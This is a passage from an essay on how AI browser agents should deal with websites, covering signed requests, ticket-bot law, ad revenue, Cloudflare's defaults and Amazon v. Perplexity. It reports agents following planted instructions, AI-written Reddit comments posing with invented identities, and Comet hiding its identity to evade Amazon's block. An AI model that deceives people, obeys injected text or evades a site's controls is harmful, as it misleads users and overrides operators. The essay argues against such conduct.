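| What the agent can sign | What it achieves | Status in the draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The site's name or the page's full address | Ties the signature to that site or page | One of the two is required |
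| Times of creation and expiry | Limits how long the signature works, ideally to 24 hours at most | Required |
| An identifier for the key | Shows which public key to use | Required |
| The address of the public key | Shows whose key it is | Recommended, and signed whenever the agent sends it |
| A random value for one use only | Lets the site notice a copied signature | Recommended |
| The type of request and the page's path | Stops anyone from reusing the signature for another action | Recommended for agents that want this protection |
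| The content of a form | Shows that nobody has altered it | Optional |

If an agent signs only the minimum, which covers the site's name but not the page, anyone who sees the request can attach the signature to a different request to the same site until it expires. A signature the agent made to view hotel photos would then also be valid on the payment page. An operator who relies on signatures for log-ins and payments would be wise to require the optional protections too.

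A valid signature proves that the sender held a private key matching the public key at that address. The operator can also recognise the signer on later visits, even if its keys change, as long as its address stays the same. Meunier and Major state that the signature does not prove who runs the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. It does not identify the user either, and the draft forbids keys that belong to a particular person. A signer with a bad reputation can abandon its address and start again at a new one.

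A signature would not have prevented the Medicare breach, though it could have given Services Australia somebody to contact in June. An agent following planted instructions would still sign its requests correctly. An agent whose user told it to try stolen passwords would too, unless its maker had prevented that. If somebody steals the private key, the company can only remove the matching public key from its list, and a site may keep accepting the stolen key until it refreshes its copy of the list.

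### Who gets left out

Signatures could still help the booking site a good deal. Suppose 150 of its 200 honest log-ins carry signatures from companies the operator trusts, and these companies keep attackers from using their agents. The site could admit those 150 and refuse the other 9,850. Compared with the filter, this would turn away 40 more honest log-ins but also block all 196 hostile ones that the filter let through.

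The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights organisation, accepts that protecting sites from aggressive bots is a good aim. But it objects, on behalf of everyone who visits websites with software, that cryptographic identification lets a site block anyone it likes, including competitors, dissidents and visitors who have not paid. If sites admitted only bots on an approved list, they could charge for a place on it, and researchers, archivists and small companies might be unable to pay. EFF also worries about accessibility tools for people with disabilities.

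The draft by Meunier and Major partly answers this. Agents can choose whether to sign, and any company, however small, can publish a key without permission from a site or a central registry. The draft also states that a missing signature is no evidence about the visitor and gives sites no grounds for treating unsigned requests differently.

That last point is hard to defend once signing becomes common. Before anyone signed, 200 of the booking site's 10,000 automated log-ins were honest, or 2%. Once 150 of those honest log-ins carry trusted signatures, only 50 of the remaining 9,850 are honest, or about 0.5%. The old filter would now admit about 48 honest unsigned log-ins and 196 hostile ones. The operator has a stronger reason to refuse all unsigned visitors, although it has learned nothing new about any particular one. EFF's concern is therefore well founded, even if no operator intends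 to shut out competitors or dissidents.

The argument for requiring signatures is much stronger for pages where visitors log in or pay than for public pages. A stranger who logs in to an account can empty it, but reading a public list of hotels usually harms no one's security. Most of EFF's examples, such as web archives, journalism and price comparison, involve public pages. An operator could require a trusted signature to log in or pay and leave public pages open to unsigned visitors, which would stop much of the fraud without shutting out archivists. An operator who requires a signature for every page needs a further reason. Some sites do admit verified fetchers to pages where they refuse unverified ones, and Amazon's security evidence against Perplexity came up in a dispute between two companies with competing commercial interests.

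### What an agent can do about it

An agent can begin by identifying itself, with a signature if its maker supports one. It may lose access to some sites as a result, since operators can more easily refuse an agent they can identify. But operators have most reason to expect attackers among automated visitors that pose as ordinary browsers, and if a disguised agent causes a problem, nobody knows whom to contact.

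An agent can also leave logging in and paying to the person it works for. Marro and colleagues give the example of a travel assistant that may check which seats are free but may not confirm or pay for a booking without human approval. They propose a file called agent-permissions.json, in which a site could state such rules for each button and link. Attackers would ignore the file, as they ignore robots.txt, but the site's operator could then concentrate on blocking visitors that break the rules. Even without such a file, the traveller's agent can find the room and pass on the link, so that the traveller enters the password and card number by hand.

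Doing the search before anyone logs in also protects the traveller's account from planted instructions. An agent that reads such instructions in a hotel review while logged out can still give bad advice, but it can't change the account's email address. Most of that protection is lost if the traveller logs in and then hands the browser back to the agent.

When a site refuses an agent on a log-in, payment or account page, the agent should stop and tell its user. The agent's confidence that its visit is harmless is a less reliable guide here than it was with server load, where it could count its requests. An agent acting on planted instructions might be just as confident. The site's operator may also know about risks the agent doesn't, such as a wave of stolen cards or an unpatched flaw.

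An agent has more freedom on public pages, but the Medicare portal's reporting interface was public too. An agent can run the searches that a search form offers. If the form doesn't return what the user wanted, the agent should report that rather than try other input to see how the server responds.

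## Protection of other users

An agent that uses its user's own account, pays with a genuine card and makes only a few requests can still harm people other than its user and the site's operator. They may be people who wanted the same seat, read the same forum or wrote the profile the agent is summarising.

### Seats, tables and appointments

Suppose a theatre puts 100 seats on sale at noon, first come, first served, and 500 people want one each. If they all try by hand and are about equally quick, each has a 20% chance of getting a seat. Now suppose 20 of the 500 send agents that can buy a seat before a person has loaded the page.

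| Each agent buys | Seats the agents take | Seats left | Chance for each of the other 480 people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (all 500 people try by hand) | 0 | 100 | 20% |
| One seat | 20 | 80 | 16.7% |
| Four seats | 80 | 20 | 4.2% |
| Five seats | 100 | 0 | 0% |

When each agent buys one seat, the 20 users get 20 seats, 16 more than they could have expected if they had bought by hand. Those 16 seats would otherwise have gone to the other 480 people. The theatre may not notice, because it sells 100 seats either way. None of the 480 can point to a seat that would have been theirs, because each person's chance of getting one fell by only about three percentage points.

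The agents' advantage lasts only while most people don't use an agent. If all 500 people sent equally fast agents, each person would again have a 20% chance of a seat. The theatre could also remove the advantage of speed by drawing lots, and an agent that entered its user once would then harm nobody. But agents could still gain an unfair advantage by entering repeatedly. If the 20 agents each entered ten times under different names, there would be 680 entries, and an honest entrant's chance of a seat would drop to 14.7%.

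Free reservations can waste places as well as redistribute them. If an agent books tables at three restaurants so that its user can choose on the night, two tables may stand empty even though other people wanted them. The same can happen with clinic and visa appointments. If a hotel booking site holds a room for a few minutes once a visitor starts to pay, an agent that starts paying for a dozen rooms to compare the final prices prevents other people from booking them during that time.

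### The BOTS Act and the ticket brokers

The U.S. *Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016*, or BOTS Act, addresses this harm in ticket sales, with the stated aim of "equitable consumer access to tickets". It forbids circumventing a technical control that a ticket seller uses to enforce its posted purchase limits or its rules on the order of purchase. It also forbids selling tickets that the seller knew, or should have known, were obtained that way. The Act covers public events at venues that hold more than 200 people.

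The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, brought the first three cases in 2021 and has brought them more often since. In a complaint dated 27 July 2026, the FTC (2026) accused the broker Elite Events of exceeding ticket limits since 2022. According to the FTC, the company used 75 accounts to buy 277 tickets to a Metallica concert with a limit of six per buyer. The proposed settlement sets a penalty of more than $10.7 million, but because the company and its owners cannot afford that much, they will pay only $300,000 unless they lied about their finances.

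The largest case so far began on 15 October 2026, when the Justice Department and the FTC sued REPS & Company, a broker in San Diego. *Ticket Broker Used 1,300 Accounts to Make $833K Off One Beyoncé Concert* (Giacomazzo, 2026) reports that REPS allegedly bought more than 18.5 million tickets since 2022. For one Beyoncé concert, it allegedly used about 1,300 accounts to buy 7,624 tickets and made $833,323 reselling them, about $109 a ticket. It also allegedly hired workers in the Philippines and gave staff a guide called the "Error Bible" for getting around Ticketmaster's restrictions.

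People did much of the work in these cases, which raised the question of whether the BOTS Act applies when no bots are used. Key Investment Group, another broker, told a federal court in Maryland that it used no bots. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Key Investment Group LLC* (2026), the court refused to dismiss the case. It held that the Act applies to "any person" and that people working together can do the same harm as bots. The FTC alleges that the broker and its co-defendants used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets to a Taylor Swift concert with a six-ticket limit. That averages 5.6 tickets per account, so every account could have stayed within the limit while the group bought 45 times as many tickets as one fan could.

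An AI agent that buys two seats for its user is not much like these brokers, and it probably doesn't violate the Act if it waits in the online queue and keeps to the ticket limit. But an agent that bypasses the queue might violate the Act, even for a single ticket, because the Act protects the order of purchase as well as the limit.

The total cost to fans is uncertain. *How to Save Audiences $11 Billion on Live Events* (Shearer, 2026) estimates that brokers and the service charges of ticketing platforms together add over $11 billion a year to the price of live events in the United States. Brokers account for only part of that sum, because the platforms collect the service charges.

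### Places meant for people

Machine-written reviews, votes and comments give other people less reason to trust what they read. If 40 guests have given a hotel an average of 3.5 stars, ten invented five-star reviews raise the average to 3.8. Travellers who sort by rating then choose a worse hotel than they think, and nearby hotels with genuine reviews lose bookings. An agent that edits a real guest's review does far less harm, because the guest did stay there.

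Researchers at the University of Zurich tested how well machine-written comments could persuade people on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where members post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, reports that the experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025. The researchers reviewed the comments before posting them but did not tell members that a machine had written them. The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* reports more than 1,700 comments in a forum of over 3.8 million members. Willison writes that the researchers used dozens of accounts, while heise online's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit* reports 13.

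Many of the comments relied on invented personal histories. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* lists a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter among the identities used. PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment* reported that the AI posts were three to six times more persuasive than human ones. This doesn't show that the AI's arguments were better, because someone who changed their mind after reading a comment from the invented survivor may have been trusting the claimed experience more than the argument.

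The researchers eventually disclosed the experiment to the forum's moderators. In an email quoted in eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*, they apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but defended the study as important enough to run "even if it meant disobeying the rules". The moderators told members in late April 2025. Reddit called the study an "improper and highly unethical experiment" (Ho, 2025, *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum*).

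The university at first stood by its approval of the study, although the principal investigator received a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The university later told 404 Media that it would not publish the results and was investigating how the researchers had worked. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* adds that Reddit's chief lawyer was considering legal action.

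The AI-written comments did harm even if they were well argued, because members gave their time to answering strangers they believed were people. Human review before posting didn't help, since readers still didn't know that an AI had written the comments.

A single comment from one person's agent does much less damage, but such comments take so little effort to write that they can fill a forum. A label would at least let readers decide whether to reply. However, a ban on AI-generated comments covers labelled ones too, and an agent that drafts a comment for its user to paste in is also evading the ban. It can still help the user find sources or test an argument, and leave the writing to them.

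### Reading and acting

Most of these harms occur when an agent buys, reserves, votes or posts. Reading seldom causes them. If the traveller's agent looks at a hotel's rooms and reviews, the next guest still finds the same rooms available and the same reviews. An operator concerned only with other users therefore has little reason to refuse an agent that only reads.

Personal information is the main exception. A user can let an agent read their own email, but the people who wrote to them have not agreed to this, and neither have the people whose profiles the agent opens. LinkedIn used its members' privacy as an argument against hiQ, a company that copied their public profiles. Such profiles are meant for uses like looking up a speaker's job title before a conference. Collecting the same person's employer, home town, running route and children's school from four sites creates a combined record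 that none of those sites published, and the person may have relied on nobody taking the trouble to assemble it. An agent can limit this harm by reading only what the task requires, keeping no copy afterwards and declining to build a file on a private individual.

### When operators have their own reasons

Operators also have commercial reasons to talk about protecting their users. Ticketmaster, for example, sells tickets and also earns fees when brokers resell them on its platform. In September 2025 the FTC and seven states sued Ticketmaster and its parent company, Live Nation. They allege that Ticketmaster opposed brokers in public while a senior executive wrote in an internal email that the companies "turn a blind eye as a matter of policy". An internal review allegedly found that five brokers controlled 6,345 accounts and held 246,407 tickets. The complaint also alleges that Ticketmaster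 rejected third-party identity checks in 2021 because they were "too effective".

Live Nation disputes the case, arguing that the FTC is punishing Ticketmaster for abuse by scalpers (Houghton, 2026, *Live Nation filing calls FTC suit "perversion" of Bots Act*). It also says that Ticketmaster was blocking 566 million bot attacks a day in late 2025, though that figure doesn't measure how many brokers got through. At a Senate hearing in January 2026, a Live Nation executive listed identity verification among its newest defences (Medill on the Hill, 2026, *Senators unite on need to solve unfair ticketing practices by automated bots*). A judge has since refused to dismiss the FTC's lawsuit (Houghton, 2026, *Ticketmaster Must Face FTC Ticket Resale Lawsuit Judge Rules*), but no court has decided whether the allegations are true.

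Even if the FTC proves all its allegations, fans still lose seats when somebody evades the ticket limit. A rule can protect people even when the operator is insincere about it. The Maryland court took a similar view of the law when Key Investment Group argued that Ticketmaster had condoned its purchases. The court wrote that whether the Act applies "does not depend on how vigorously a ticket issuer enforces its policies".

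An agent isn't justified in opening extra accounts or skipping ahead to keep seats from brokers, because it can't know whether the next seat would have gone to a broker or to a fan who was waiting. If brokers will take every seat an honest agent leaves, its restraint helps only them, and that is a fair reason for the user to want an agent in the queue.

Suspicion is more useful against rules that forbid more than the harmful behaviour. According to ConductAtlas' summary, *Prohibited Automated Purchasing (Anti-Bot Policy)*, Ticketmaster's terms forbid using automated tools either to buy tickets or to interact with its website. Other fans clearly lose when software buys a hundred seats, but it is much harder to name a fan who loses when an agent checks what time the doors open, so the ban on interacting with the website probably serves some other interest. This objection has little force against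 r/changemyview's ban on AI comments, which was the community's own rule.

### Why the user's permission is not enough

The traveller can accept many risks for themselves, such as letting the agent see their calendar, spend their money and perhaps book the wrong room, because they will bear the consequences of a mistake. But they cannot accept a loss on behalf of the 480 people who wanted the same seats, or agree on behalf of a forum's members that a machine may pose as one of them. Even with their university's approval, the Zurich researchers still needed the consent of the people they were writing to.

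An agent can't get consent from a site's other users, because it doesn't know who they are. The site's operator can at least set one rule for everyone, such as a ticket limit or a ban on machine-written comments. When such a rule plausibly protects other users, an agent should not ignore it just because its own user wants it to.

The traveller has no right to buy tickets through ten accounts or review a hotel they have never visited, so an agent would not gain that right even if it inherited its user's access, as Bandara and colleagues argue it should. The traveller may join a queue, and an agent that takes one place in it and waits its turn is much like a friend who queues for them. But an agent that reaches the checkout before anybody else can load the page is using an advantage the traveller never had.

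## Advertising revenue that depends on human attention

A read-only agent rarely harms a site's other users, but it can cost the operator income if adverts fund the page. Reading slowly and being honest about what it is doesn't help much, because the advertiser wanted a person to see the advert.

### How a page view becomes money

When the traveller opens a travel magazine's guide to Lisbon, the page arrives with empty advertising spaces and a script that requests adverts from an advertising company. That company usually auctions the spaces to advertisers while the page loads. When the winning advert appears, the company counts one impression, and the advertiser owes a price normally quoted per thousand impressions. The magazine receives what remains after the companies in between take their shares.

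Other adverts, which may include a booking site's sponsored listings, earn money only when somebody clicks on them. Brands that sell on Amazon can buy similar listings there, so Amazon has advertising revenue at stake in its dispute with Perplexity.

An on-demand fetcher typically does not load the script that starts this process. The fetchers that Chen and colleagues tested did not request the script file on a test page. Without the ad script there is no auction and no impression, so the magazine pays to send the page and earns nothing from it.

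A browser agent does run the script, so an advert loads. The industry usually counts a display advert as viewable once half of it has been on screen for a second, and an agent's browser can meet that standard with no person watching. Advertising companies therefore try to filter out automated impressions before billing advertisers. The magazine again earns nothing from the impressions they catch. Advertisers pay for the ones they miss, and those who notice will bid less for space on that site. An agent's click does more direct damage, since a hotel may pay far more for one click on its listing than for one impression.

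### What one visit costs

The operator loses only the views that a person would otherwise have made:

```
loss = pages read by the agent
       × revenue per human view
       × share of those views the person would otherwise have made
```

Suppose the agent reads 20 pages of the magazine, the magazine earns 1.2 cents in advertising each time a human views a page, and the traveller would have read a quarter of those pages without the agent (all three figures are invented). The magazine loses 20 × 1.2 × 0.25 = 6 cents.

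The agent can count the pages and the operator knows its revenue per view, but nobody can observe what share of the pages the traveller would have read without an agent. The magazine's loss therefore ranges from nothing, if the traveller would have read none of them, to 24 cents, if they would have read them all. The share also varies between the sites an agent visits for the same task. A site that the traveller would never have checked by hand loses no views to the agent and may gain a customer.

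The formula leaves out some longer-term effects. Someone who never visits the magazine won't subscribe to it or remember its name. A booking site, however, earns a commission if the traveller books, and that could easily exceed the few cents of lost advertising. Lee's *Say it once*, a Cloudflare announcement of August 2026, similarly contrasts an online shop, which may want AI companies to crawl everything so that a chatbot recommends its sofas, with a publisher funded by adverts, which may want only the crawling that sends it readers.

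### How many visits AI answers displace

The best evidence on the disputed factor comes from search engines. *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026) summarises a Pew Research Center study of 68,879 Google searches by 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked an ordinary result 8% of the time when an AI summary appeared above the results, and 15% of the time when there was no summary. They clicked a source cited in the summary 1% of the time.

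If the summaries caused the whole difference, they removed seven clicks from every hundred searches, or nearly half of the clicks expected without them. Pew does not claim that the summaries caused all of it. Google may tend to show summaries for questions that a short answer settles anyway, and Pew had to rerun the searches to identify which ones had produced a summary. IBM's *Cloudflare wants to save the internet from the risks of “zero-click” content* reports that the marketing company Ahrefs found a somewhat smaller drop in clicks, 34.5%. Both measurements are more than a year old and concern summaries on a results page, not agents.

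Pew's figures support arguments from both publishers and AI companies. A publisher that loses nearly half of its visitors from search may have to close. An AI company can reply that 93 of every hundred summaries displaced no visit, since most of the people who saw them would not have clicked anyway. Both are right, but the formula needs the second figure because it calculates the cost of a single answer.

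The displaced share is therefore probably a few per cent for a quick factual question. It is likely to be much higher for an errand such as booking a hotel, because without an agent the traveller would have had to look through somebody's pages to find a room. The invented figure of a quarter may be far too high for a question about Lisbon's trams and too low for a hotel search.

### Pages fetched for each visitor sent

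Publishers more often cite Cloudflare's crawl-to-refer ratio, which is the number of web pages a company's software requests divided by the number of visits that arrive from that company's services. The June 2025 figures below come from Cloudflare (2025), and the later ones from Chowdhury.

| Company | June 2025 | July 2025 | Mid-2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | 14 | – | About 5 |
| Perplexity | – | 194 | About 190 |
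| OpenAI | 1,700 | About 1,100 | High hundreds |
| Anthropic | 73,000 | 38,000 | About 4,600 in late June, under 2,000 in July |

People still cite the 2025 figures, although Anthropic's ratio has since fallen by more than 95%. Part of that fall may come from a change in counting, because Anthropic was splitting its traffic among separately named bots at the time. In July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI still requested over a hundred times as many pages as Google for each visitor they sent to a site.

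Chowdhury warns that the ratios can overstate the imbalance because a visit that starts in a phone app often has no record of where it came from. Cloudflare also sells tools for blocking and charging these crawlers, so it benefits when the ratios look alarming.

The ratio of pages read to visits sent back doesn't measure what a site loses. A company that collects pages for training sends no visitors back, and training made up 52% of the crawler requests that Cloudflare classified in June 2026. But when a training crawler copies an old article that nobody reads, the site loses no visits at the time. Any loss comes later, if the model's answers replace visits. If the traveller's agent reads 20 pages and the traveller then opens one of them to book, the agent's ratio is 20 to 1, which is closer to Google's than to OpenAI's.

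### Cloudflare's defaults for pages with adverts

On 1 July 2026, Lee and Becker announced in *Your site, your rules* that Cloudflare's Search, Agent and Training settings would have new defaults from 15 September. Cloudflare revised these defaults in August.

| Category | What the visitor does | Default for new domains, as announced in July | As revised in August |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search | Indexes pages to answer questions later | Allow | Allow |
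| Agent | Acts for a person in real time | Block on pages with adverts | No block announced |
| Training | Takes pages to train a model | Block on pages with adverts | Disallow if the owner earns from adverts, otherwise no block |

Lee and Becker reason that an advert on a page shows the owner meant a person to see it. On such pages Cloudflare would "treat human attention as the end goal" and keep out visitors that might prevent that attention. It would still allow search, because search is the automated traffic that most naturally sends people back.

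This guess is sensible for a magazine, but weaker for a booking site that shows a single advert beside the rooms it wants to sell. Cloudflare's software also has to detect the adverts. The 2025 version compared each page with about 400 patterns from ad blockers' lists, and could then block AI bots on every page under the same hostname. A help page with no adverts could be closed to AI bots because articles on the same hostname had some.

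The revised default covers fewer sites and fewer visitors. When owners add a domain to Cloudflare, they can tick a box to say they earn money from pages with adverts. Ticking it sets Training to Disallow, while owners who don't tick it start with no blocks. Lee mentions no default against agents for either group, so the plan no longer seems to block the traveller's agent by default.

The 15 September change mainly affected crawlers that serve both search and training. Rijo (2026) explains in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* that under the Disallow setting, Google, Apple and Microsoft may keep crawling for search, while the site uses robots.txt to ask them not to train on its pages. Cloudflare blocks the training-only crawlers of Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI outright. If an owner picks the stricter Block setting, Cloudflare now shuts out all of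 these crawlers, even for search.

A default is weak evidence of what an operator wants. An operator who ticked a box about advertising income may never have thought about AI training. Cloudflare also writes the matching lines into new customers' robots.txt files unless they switch this off. Manic (2026), in *Cloudflare Will Write Your Robots.txt, And It Has A Point*, objects that Cloudflare's three settings cannot express a policy for one particular crawler. An operator with a private agreement with one AI company could therefore publish a file that turns that company away until somebody edits it.

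A setting that departs from the default is better evidence of what an operator wants. Rijo reports that 17% of Cloudflare's sites block training and under 1% block search. That is consistent with operators wanting visitors, although an operator who simply dislikes AI training would choose the same settings. If a new site blocks agents through Cloudflare, someone there probably chose to, but the agent usually can't tell whether the site is new or which setting stopped it.

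### Paying per crawl or per use

Operators can charge AI companies for access instead of blocking them. Since July 2025, Cloudflare has been testing Pay Per Crawl, a service for this, with a limited group of sites. An operator can allow, block or charge each AI crawler that Cloudflare recognises. A crawler that has to pay receives status 402, "Payment Required", and a price. It can leave, or repeat the request with a header that accepts the price. If it accepts, Cloudflare delivers the page, collects the money and passes it to the operator. This gives 402 a practical use, but only between Cloudflare and its customers.

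The price per crawl is a poor measure of lost advertising revenue. TechCentral.ie's *Cloudflare will start blocking AI crawlers by default on pages with adverts* (2026) points out that an AI company can crawl an article once and use it a thousand times. Suppose the company pays 0.2 cents for the crawl and uses the article in a thousand answers. If 70 of those answers each displace a view worth 1.2 cents, the publisher loses 84 cents in advertising revenue.

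In July 2026, Cloudflare began an experiment with the AI search companies Ceramic.ai and You.com in which publishers are paid when an answer draws on their content. This should track lost advertising revenue better than payment per crawl does. But publishers have to trust someone else's count of the answers, while they can see crawls in their own logs.

Payment per page suits a user-directed agent better than a crawler, because the agent usually fetches a page for one person and uses it once. In the magazine example, the operator would break even at 1.2 × 0.25 = 0.3 cents a page. The lost advertising revenue could never exceed 1.2 cents a page, so a much higher price must cover something else. The calculation fails when an AI company shares one stored copy among many users, because the magazine might then collect only 0.3 cents for two hundred readers.

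### Whether readers owe their attention

An operator might argue that the traveller owes the magazine something even if the law doesn't require it. The magazine paid to have the guide to Lisbon written and gives it away on the understanding that adverts will cover the cost. A reader who takes the guide without the adverts is relying on other readers to put up with them. If everyone sent an agent, the magazine would have to charge for the guide or stop publishing it.

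The opposing view is that readers never agreed to give adverts their attention in exchange for content. People have long skipped newspaper adverts and left the room during commercial breaks, and few think this cheats the newspaper or broadcaster. On this view, a publisher sells advertisers a chance of being noticed and accepts the risk that readers will ignore the adverts. Online adverts may also slow pages and track readers, which makes the supposed bargain worse than the one newspapers offered.

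The newspaper comparison is imperfect. Advertisers pay for an advert to be displayed, so the publisher earns its fee even if the reader ignores the advert, but loses it if the reader sends an agent instead. Ignoring adverts does reduce revenue over time, because advertisers pay less for space that everyone ignores, but it doesn't remove the fee for the single visit that an agent is deciding about.

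One can also reject the duty to look at adverts and still think an operator may refuse automated visitors. The operator has no obligation to give away its work, such as a guide to Lisbon, so it may decline to serve visitors that can't give adverts any attention.

### The German ad-blocker cases

German courts have heard a similar case. Axel Springer, the publisher of *Bild* and *Die Welt*, sued Eyeo, the company behind the browser extension Adblock Plus. The extension hides adverts, and Eyeo charged some large advertisers to let theirs through. Springer called this unfair competition.

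Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled for Eyeo in April 2018. It reasoned that users choose whether to install Eyeo's ad-blocking extension, and it saw too little evidence that ad blocking would destroy free content on the web. The extension also didn't bypass any defence Springer had set up against ad blockers. The court added that Springer could protect itself, for instance by locking out readers who refused to switch the extension off.

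Springer then turned to copyright law, arguing that the code of its web pages is a computer program and that an ad blocker unlawfully alters the program while the browser builds the page. The appeal court in Hamburg rejected this argument. In July 2025 the Federal Court of Justice set that ruling aside in part and sent the case back, because the Hamburg court had not established which parts of the code copyright might protect or whether the ad blocker altered them. The Federal Court did not hold that ad blocking is unlawful.

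The 2018 decision helps the traveller less than it first appears to. The court did not require readers to look at adverts, but it relied on the publisher's freedom to shut out those who wouldn't. A no-agents rule is one way to exercise that freedom. An agent that poses as an ordinary browser is circumventing the publisher's block, which the court noted Adblock Plus had not done. The ruling concerns German competition law, so it doesn't settle the matter in other countries, but its reasoning does not support evasion.

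An agent also differs from an ad blocker in ways that mostly strengthen the operator's case. A person with an ad blocker still visits the site, which can ask them to switch it off or offer them a subscription. When an agent reads the guide and reports back, the magazine can't do either. An ad blocker shows its user the publisher's page with some pieces missing, whereas an agent may provide a summary that replaces the page. However, the 2025 copyright argument may not fit a fetcher that only copies the text and never builds the page in a browser, because such a fetcher doesn't alter the page's code in the way Springer complained of. The copying may still raise copyright questions of its own.

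### What would satisfy the operator

An operator that cares only about advertising income has no objection to agents as such. It wants the money or the people who bring it in, and an agent can sometimes supply one or the other.

Payment is the most direct remedy. If the magazine charges 0.3 cents a page, the traveller's agent could pay 6 cents for its 20 pages, within a spending limit the traveller has set. Few sites can take these payments today. Proposals such as Chowdhury's terms.txt file would let any site publish its prices, but until operators adopt one, agents will more often get a plain 403 than a price.

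A link is easy to provide, but it helps the publisher only if somebody follows it. At Pew's rates, websites lost seven clicks for every hundred AI summaries and got back about one through the cited sources, so a link under a complete answer does little for the publisher. The traveller is much more likely to follow a link to a hotel room, because they need the page to book. If the agent narrows the search and the traveller then opens three pages in an ordinary browser, the site recovers 3.6 of the 6 cents.

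Some operators now indicate that they expect a link. Cloudflare is testing a line in robots.txt, "use=reference", which means visitors may index a page, quote from it and link back, but not reproduce it in full. Cloudflare adds the line automatically for customers of its older managed robots.txt service, so it may be a default that the operator never considered. It is still a reasonable guide for an agent, which should repeat only enough of an article to answer the question and link to the page for the rest.

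The remaining option is for the traveller to visit the page themselves. An agent that is refused access to a page with adverts can give the traveller the address and explain what it was looking for, such as the magazine's list of quiet hotels near the conference centre. The traveller spends a minute or two reading, and the magazine earns its 1.2 cents.

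## Exclusion of competitors

A payment or a link may satisfy an operator that loses advertising income, but it will not satisfy one that refuses agents because they lead its customers to competitors. If the traveller's agent finds the same room for less on another site, the first site loses a booking because the agent did its job well, and a more careful agent would have caused the same loss.

### How a refusal protects a market position

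Refusing automated visitors can make prices harder to compare. Suppose 100 travellers usually book through the fourth site, which earns €30 on each room, and a rival sells the same rooms for €15 less. The fourth site can keep its price and lose every traveller who compares, or match the rival's price and keep all 100.

| Travellers who compare prices | Earnings at the old price | Earnings after matching the rival |
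| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 80 × €30 = €2,400 | 100 × €15 = €1,500 |
| 50 | 50 × €30 = €1,500 | €1,500 |
| 60 | 40 × €30 = €1,200 | €1,500 |

While only 20 travellers compare prices, the site earns more by keeping its price. If agents raise that number to 60, the site earns more by matching the rival, and the other 40 travellers save €15 each without comparing prices. The site may be able to keep the number below 50 and avoid the price cut by refusing agents.

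This works only if travellers still visit the site themselves. If they book one of the rooms their agents found, the fourth site loses their business however low its price. A small shop that refuses agents mostly hides its own goods from buyers, whereas a shop as large as Amazon can expect many people to look there anyway.

McSherry, Noble and Crocker (2026), in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation, Alliance for Responsible Data Collection*, point out that comparison tools lead shoppers to retailers they might not otherwise have considered. They add that companies have used hacking law against such tools for decades, and cite Southwest Airlines' case against a fare-comparison company in the early 2000s. Their clients, including the browser maker Mozilla, supported Perplexity against Amazon.

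An operator may also want to keep customers using its own assistant. The company whose assistant a shopper asks first can influence which shops the shopper sees, and a shop that people reach only through another company's assistant becomes one supplier among many. Modern Retail (2025) reported in November that Amazon had added ChatGPT-User to the visitors its site turns away. It quoted Scot Wingo, whose company helps brands sell through AI agents, as saying that Amazon wants to be the internet's "front door" and not just its back end.

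Finally, a website can refuse automated visitors to keep a rival from getting data it can't build a product without. This reason applies more to crawlers than to the traveller's agent, but the company behind the agent might build a catalogue from what thousands of its agents read.

### The freedom to choose partners

A firm can turn a competitor away without doing anything wrong. A restaurant may decline to appear in a delivery app, and a publisher may sell through one bookshop and not another. Amazon appeals to this freedom when it compares shopping agents with delivery apps and online travel agencies, which it says "respect service provider decisions whether or not to participate".

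There are good reasons to let a shop exclude competitors. A shop that has spent years building up its reviews, deliveries and returns has less reason to improve them if any competitor may build on them for free. The shop also has to deal with mistakes that agents make. If an agent orders shoes in the wrong size, the customer will probably return them to the shop, not to the agent's maker. The two companies can agree in advance who pays for such returns, but when an agent comes uninvited, there is no such agreement.

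If websites had a duty to serve competitors, somebody would also have to set the price and conditions, which courts and regulators are not well placed to do. The freedom to refuse them is valuable to small companies as well as large ones. A small hotel chain that wants to deal directly with its guests may have little else to protect it from a much larger company whose agent comes between them.

Amazon's comparison is imperfect because a delivery app advertises the restaurant's food to the public, while a browser agent visits on behalf of one customer who already has an Amazon account. The agent is more like an office assistant, who needs no partnership with a stationer to order stationery for an employer. But Perplexity isn't quite like the assistant, because it supplies the same software to many shoppers and has its own commercial interest in where they shop.

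Competition law limits a website's freedom to refuse competitors mainly when its owner dominates a market. Under European law, a dominant firm that has never given competitors access generally commits an abuse by refusing it only if they cannot do without it, according to *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe. Authorities can act more easily against a dominant firm that withdraws access it has already given.

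### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI search company, released a browser called Comet in 2025. Comet works much like other browsers, but it has an assistant that users can ask to do things such as find a product on Amazon and buy it. The assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on how to navigate.

SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Amazon had asked Perplexity about a year earlier to stop using its shopping agents, and that Perplexity agreed but resumed with Comet. Comet's assistant did not identify itself to Amazon as an agent, which made it hard to block. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed the assistant's declared identity after Amazon first managed to block it.

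Amazon said that agents should operate openly and let shops opt out. It also said that Comet gave customers a "significantly degraded shopping and customer service experience", and argued in court that the assistant created security risks.

Amazon had commercial reasons too. It launched its own AI shopping agents in 2025, and SiliconANGLE notes that one of them, Help Me Decide, still needs a person to look at the site. Bloomberg's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Amazon began answering searches in its shop with an assistant, Alexa for Shopping, which appears by default. SiliconANGLE suggests that Amazon's main concern might be the tens of billions of dollars it could lose in advertising.

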